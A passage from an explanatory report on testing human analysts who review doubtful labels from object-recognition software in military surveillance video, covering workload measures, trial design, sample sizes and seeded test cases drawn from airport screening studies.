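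A unit could combine the three by choosing among them according to how each label will be used. Labels that feed traffic counts could go forward unreviewed. Doubtful objects at fixed sites could wait for review. Anything that might lead to the use of weapons could stay labeled unknown until an analyst has looked at it, and the unit could pass the object's position at once to any friendly troops nearby. A held case that expires would also become unknown, so that the software's label doesn't take effect just because time ran out.

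If the threshold changes with the length of the queue, each unreviewed label should also include its score and the threshold in force at the time. Otherwise a customer who reads "truck" in two reports cannot tell that one label needed a score of 0.85 in a quiet hour and the other only 0.60 in a busy one.

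## How to test analysts and software together

Before relying on a deferral rate, a unit should test it with real analysts working through a realistic queue. Testing the software alone is easier. The *Draft ActEV SRL Eval Plan* (2024) from NIST, the US standards agency, describes a typical test of this kind, in which developers run their software on a shared set of multi-camera video and send the output to a server for scoring.

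Testing the software alone can show how often its labels are right at each confidence score, and so how many cases a threshold of 0.80 would defer to analysts. It doesn't measure how long analysts take over those cases, how accurate they are when the queue is long, or when their attention starts to fail. Suppose two units use the same software and each defers 120 cases an hour to four analysts. If the analysts in one unit average 90 seconds a case and those in the other average 130, the first unit will keep up and the second will fall behind, even though the software's test score is the same in both.

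Testing the analysts alone is misleading too. *The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf* (Cazares 2015) gives an invented example of air cargo screening. One scanner flags 90 of 100 real threats, and a better scanner then examines only the flagged items. The better scanner catches 88 of the 90 threats, or 98 percent, but the two together catch only 88 percent because the second never examines the ten that the first missed. Analysts reviewing deferred cases are in the second scanner's position. To score the whole system, an evaluator has to start with every object in the imagery and follow each one to the final report.

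### Measuring workload

A test that measures only accuracy can miss that a crew is close to its limit, since people can sometimes stay accurate for a while by trying harder. Cazares therefore recommends also measuring throughput, usability and workload. She suggests measuring workload with the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire on which people rate factors such as mental demand, time pressure and effort soon after finishing a task.

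*Investigation of the sensitivity of physiological, performance, and subjective measures* (Tripp, Nelson and colleagues, 2014), an Air Force study, compared this questionnaire with other measures on imagery tasks. The participants were 20 current and former students of a school for intelligence analysts in Ohio. Each watched 20 one-minute clips of real full-motion and wide-area footage and counted things such as motorbikes or people entering a building. An analyst with more than 20 years' experience wrote the tasks, five others rated their difficulty, and the researchers kept the easiest and the hardest.

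| Measure | Difference between easy and hard tasks |
|---|---|
| Counting error | Clearly larger on hard tasks |
| Questionnaire, overall workload | Higher on hard tasks |
| Questionnaire, time pressure | No significant difference |
| Eye tracking | Shorter blinks, fixations and eye movements on hard tasks, but narrower pupils |
| Heart rate and its variability | No significant difference |

The narrower pupils were a surprise because most earlier studies found that pupils widen under load. The researchers also tested many eye measures without correcting for the number of tests, so some differences may be due to chance. For a unit with a small budget, the questionnaire and a record of errors look like better value than sensors.

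The time-pressure ratings probably stayed the same because nothing in the experiment hurried anyone. Every clip lasted a minute, and no other cases were waiting. A deferral test needs a queue of cases to create time pressure.

The Army ran its own evaluation of Advanced Video Activity Analytics, a system for searching large stores of drone and other surveillance video. Wilson and Patel (2015), in *Cognitive Load Assessment for Intelligence Analysts through FMV (FMV) Analytics*, describe a pilot test in April 2014 and a fuller event that June at Fort Huachuca in Arizona. Experienced soldiers searched for specified targets in four ten-minute scenarios. In two of them, they could filter out poor-quality video using a score the software gave each clip. Different soldiers had the filter on different scenarios, so that an easy scenario would not favour searching with or without it.

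| | Without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| Videos returned by a search | 14.1 | 6.3 |
| Videos viewed | 5.4 | 3.7 |
| Main targets found | 57% | 80% |
| Average time to find a main target | 2.6 minutes | 6.0 minutes |
| Workload estimated from brain activity (0 to 1) | 0.65 | 0.65 |

The rise from 57 to 80 percent could easily be due to chance. The averages and their spread fit 8 successes in 14 searches without the filter and 12 in 15 with it. Wilson and Patel say their sample was too small for standard statistics.

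One explanation for the longer search times with the filter is that analysts without it found fewer targets, and those were more obvious and so quicker to spot. Similarly, a crew's average review time can rise because it has started solving harder cases.

Six of the soldiers wore headsets that recorded their brain activity, and they also responded to occasional sounds while they searched. Average workload was the same in both conditions, but one soldier missed several sounds during a filtered scenario. An average over the whole crew could hide one overloaded person, so an evaluator should also look at each analyst's results.

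### What a trial should vary

The Air Force clips lasted 20 minutes in total and the Army scenarios 40. Both tests were too short to detect a decline like the one in the drone simulation, where students' accuracy in judging tanks began to fall only after about 45 minutes. Neither test sent analysts a stream of doubtful cases at a rate they could not control.

A better trial also needs imagery whose correct labels are already established. In 2013 Cordova and colleagues called for such "truthed" data sets, along with standard test plans and agreed metrics. Doubtful cases are hard to label because the objects that confuse the software may also confuse the experts. Exercises can avoid this problem if someone on the ground records where each vehicle stood.

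With a suitable set of cases, the unit in the invented example could vary four things.

| What to vary | Possible settings | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Watch length | Two-hour sessions, scored by half-hour | When accuracy or speed starts to fall |
| Arrival rate | 90 or 120 cases an hour, and a 30-minute surge to 240 | Whether analysts hurry, and how long the backlog lasts |
| Prevalence | 20% and 2% | How many more targets analysts miss when targets are rare |
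| Staffing | Three, four or five analysts | How the crew copes when someone is absent |

Watch length and arrival rate need to be tested together. Buser (2023), in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, reports a four-month field study in which airport screeners examined X-ray images for up to an hour at a time. Their hit rate fell during a session only when they had many images to examine per minute. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre on airport security, describes an earlier checkpoint study in which hit rates began to drop after ten minutes under a high workload. Testing long watches only in quiet hours could therefore lead to approval of a watch length that is too long for busy hours.

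The surge should also come at different times in different sessions. If it always came in the second hour, the evaluator could not separate its effect from that of fatigue. The surge has to end at least an hour before the session does, so the crew has time to clear the backlog.

Testing every combination of these arrival rates, prevalences and crew sizes once would take 18 two-hour sessions and about 144 analyst-hours. Testers could save time by running the intended setting several times, then changing one factor at a time. With three analysts instead of four, for example, the crew could complete at most 120 cases an hour, the same number that arrive, so the trial would show whether they let the queue grow or start to rush.

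At the intended setting, the queueing formula predicts an average wait of 46 seconds, with about 2 percent of cases waiting more than five minutes. If the waits are much longer in several sessions, the sizing rule has failed. To help find the cause, the log should record when each case arrived, when an analyst opened and closed it, and what the software and the analyst each decided. Long reviews suggest that review time was poorly estimated. If review times are normal, the long waits suggest clustered arrivals or too much time off task.

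The evaluator can also use the log to count the errors made on the same imagery by the software alone and by the software with its analysts. If the analysts do not reduce the total, deferral only adds time.

### How many targets a trial needs

Rare targets make a trial slow. At 2 percent prevalence, an analyst who reviews 40 cases an hour encounters 0.8 targets an hour, so it takes 125 analyst-hours to encounter 100 targets. At the invented example's rate of 30 cases an hour per analyst, it would take 167.

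Even 100 targets give only a rough answer. If analysts find 80 of them, the true hit rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 71 to 87 percent. Comparing two conditions, such as the first and second hours of a watch, takes more. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between hit rates p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5 percent level of significance, the number of targets needed in each condition is roughly:

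n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

For a fall from 80 to 70 percent, n is about 290.

| Prevalence | Targets per analyst-hour | Hours for 100 targets | Hours for 290 targets in each of two conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.8 | 125 | 725 |
| 5% | 2 | 50 | 290 |
| 20% | 8 | 12.5 | 73 |
| 50% | 20 | 5 | 29 |

These figures are valid only if every judgment is independent. In practice, one analyst's mistakes resemble each other, so a trial with four people needs more targets than this and still provides little evidence of how a fifth person would perform.

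In the invented example, 20 percent of the cases in the deferred queue contain targets, so the trial is practical for targets in general. But if only one of the 120 cases the queue receives each hour contains a missile launcher, a trial with 100 launchers would require 12,000 reviews, or 300 analyst-hours at 40 reviews an hour.

### What happens when evaluators add targets

The obvious remedy is to put more targets into the test. Cazares suggests that evaluators can save money by testing a detection system on a set in which half the items contain a threat, then calculating its predictive value for the prevalence they expect in actual use.

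This calculation works for a scanner with fixed settings, because its hit and false-alarm rates stay the same regardless of how many threats there are. Analysts, however, demand more evidence when targets are rare. Suppose an analyst has a hit rate of 90 percent and a false-alarm rate of 20 percent at 50 percent prevalence. The calculation would predict that at 2 percent prevalence the analyst still misses one target in ten and that 8 percent of the analyst's reports are correct. With a stricter response criterion, the same analyst might have a hit rate of 71 percent and a false-alarm rate of 2 percent. Then 42 percent of the reports would be correct, but the analyst would miss nearly three targets in ten.

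Nor does the usual sensitivity formula fully correct for this. In the example d′ rises from 2.12 to 2.61, as though the analyst had become better at seeing targets. Buser's laboratory experiment with screeners supported a different measure for X-ray images, one that allows for more variation among images with targets than among images without them:

dₐ = √[2 ÷ (1 + s²)] × [z(H) − s × z(F)]

Here, s is the spread of the evidence in images without a target divided by the spread in images with one. Studies of X-ray screening have found that an s of 0.6 works well, and with that value dₐ is 2.17 in both conditions. A military unit would have to estimate s from its own imagery.

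Observers also learn the pattern of a test. Silk (1995), in *A Model of False Alarms in Target Acquisition by Human Observers*, analysed Army experiments in which people searched infrared images for vehicles. In one experiment, about 85 percent of the images contained exactly one target. When the researchers altered a vehicle to make it harder to see, observers raised more false alarms elsewhere, although the background was identical. Silk concluded that observers had learned to expect one target per image and picked something else when they missed it.

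In another experiment, most images contained three to seven targets, and observers raised about 20 times as many false alarms. Some of that gap may be because the images showed scale models instead of real vehicles, but Silk attributed it mainly to what observers expected. Those expectations affected hit rates much less.

A unit can limit these effects by comparing conditions, such as a one-hour and a two-hour watch, on the artificially rich queue, and estimating the actual miss rate from a smaller number of sessions at realistic prevalence. Analysts should practise at the relevant prevalence before scoring begins, so that their expectations have time to adjust.

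### Seeded cases in service

A trial measures analysts who know they are being tested, on imagery chosen beforehand. Once the system is in service, a unit can keep measuring performance by seeding the normal queue with cases whose answers it already knows. The idea predates airport screening. Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, trace its basic principles to a 1964 discussion of radar monitors and industrial inspection.

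Airports test X-ray screeners with threat image projection. The X-ray machine adds a stored image of a weapon or bomb to the picture of a passenger's bag. When the screener presses the button for a suspected threat, the system immediately shows whether the threat was fictional. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without the added image.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed four years of data from one European airport, covering 728 screeners and about 1.2 million projected threat images. The machines were set to add a threat image to 2.9 percent of bags. To find out how many of these images it takes to tell good screeners from poor ones, the researchers measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people rather than luck.

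About 100 seeded cases per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, provided that the images were hard enough for screeners to miss more than a tenth of them. That is adequate for a first indication, but the researchers recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, when a score has consequences for the person. Reliability grows with the number of cases according to the Spearman–Brown formula:

r₂ = k × r₁ ÷ [1 + (k − 1) × r₁]

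r₁ is the reliability of the original set, and r₂ is the reliability of a set k times as large. If 100 cases give a reliability of 0.7, reaching 0.8 takes about 171 cases and reaching 0.9 takes about 386.

In the invented example, seeding 3 percent would add 3.6 cases an hour to the 120 and raise utilization from 75 to 77 percent. Each analyst would see 0.9 seeded cases an hour and would need about 111 hours at the desk to reach 100, or about 430 to reach 386, so it would be unfair to judge an individual on a week's results. The whole crew would see about 600 seeded cases a week. If all of them contained targets, that would be roughly enough to detect a fall in the hit rate from 80 to 70 percent between the first and second halves of a watch.

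Scores on projected threats also predicted how well screeners did when testers tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. This matters because a seeded case is useful only if finding it takes the same skill as finding a real target. A military unit could run a similar check by parking a vehicle at a known place during an exercise and seeing whether a report arrives.

The airport's system recorded only hits and misses, so a screener who flagged every bag would have scored 100 percent. In the infrared experiments, Silk found that observers differed much more in their readiness to report a target than in their ability to see one. A unit should also include test cases that it knows contain no target, or it will reward analysts for raising false alarms.

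### Risks in a live military queue

Seeding fictional targets is too dangerous in live video that supports troops. An analyst who sees a fictional launcher near a patrol may warn the patrol by chat before recording a decision in the review software, and so before learning that the launcher was fictional. Airports avoid this problem because they can tell a screener that a bomb was fictional before anyone opens the bag. Seeding is safer in a review queue, provided that the software reveals the seeded case as soon as the analyst decides and blocks any report about it.

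A seeded object could also enter a database as real, or become training data for the recognition software. The unit needs to give every seeded case a hidden marker that stays with it through each of those systems.

Seeding rare targets could also lead analysts to reasonably assume that any launcher is a test. If the queue holds one real launcher an hour and the unit seeds 3.6 more, nearly four in five of the launchers that analysts see will be fake. Seeding a mixture of ordinary vehicles, empty cases and only a few launchers would reduce this risk, but the unit would then need months to measure how well analysts find launchers.

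Poorly made fakes make it easier for analysts to guess which targets are fake. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked screeners to rate projected threats for visible flaws. Screeners considered about a third of the images unrealistic, according to Buser and colleagues. An analyst who learns to spot the flaws may score well on seeded cases without getting better at finding real targets.

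Some airport systems avoid the problem by inserting complete recorded images of bags, which staff can check beforehand for realism and difficulty. The equivalent for a review queue is an archived case with a known answer. The case would need matching context, such as the preceding minute of video. Otherwise an analyst could compare it with yesterday's picture of the same place and see that it did not belong.

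Seeded cases also take up time when the crew has none to spare. Suspending them during a surge frees time for real cases but leaves the unit with no measure of accuracy when errors are most likely. The unit could instead have a second analyst review a sample of the surge's real cases the next day without seeing the first analyst's answers. This takes no time during the surge and adds no false targets that someone on the ground could act on.
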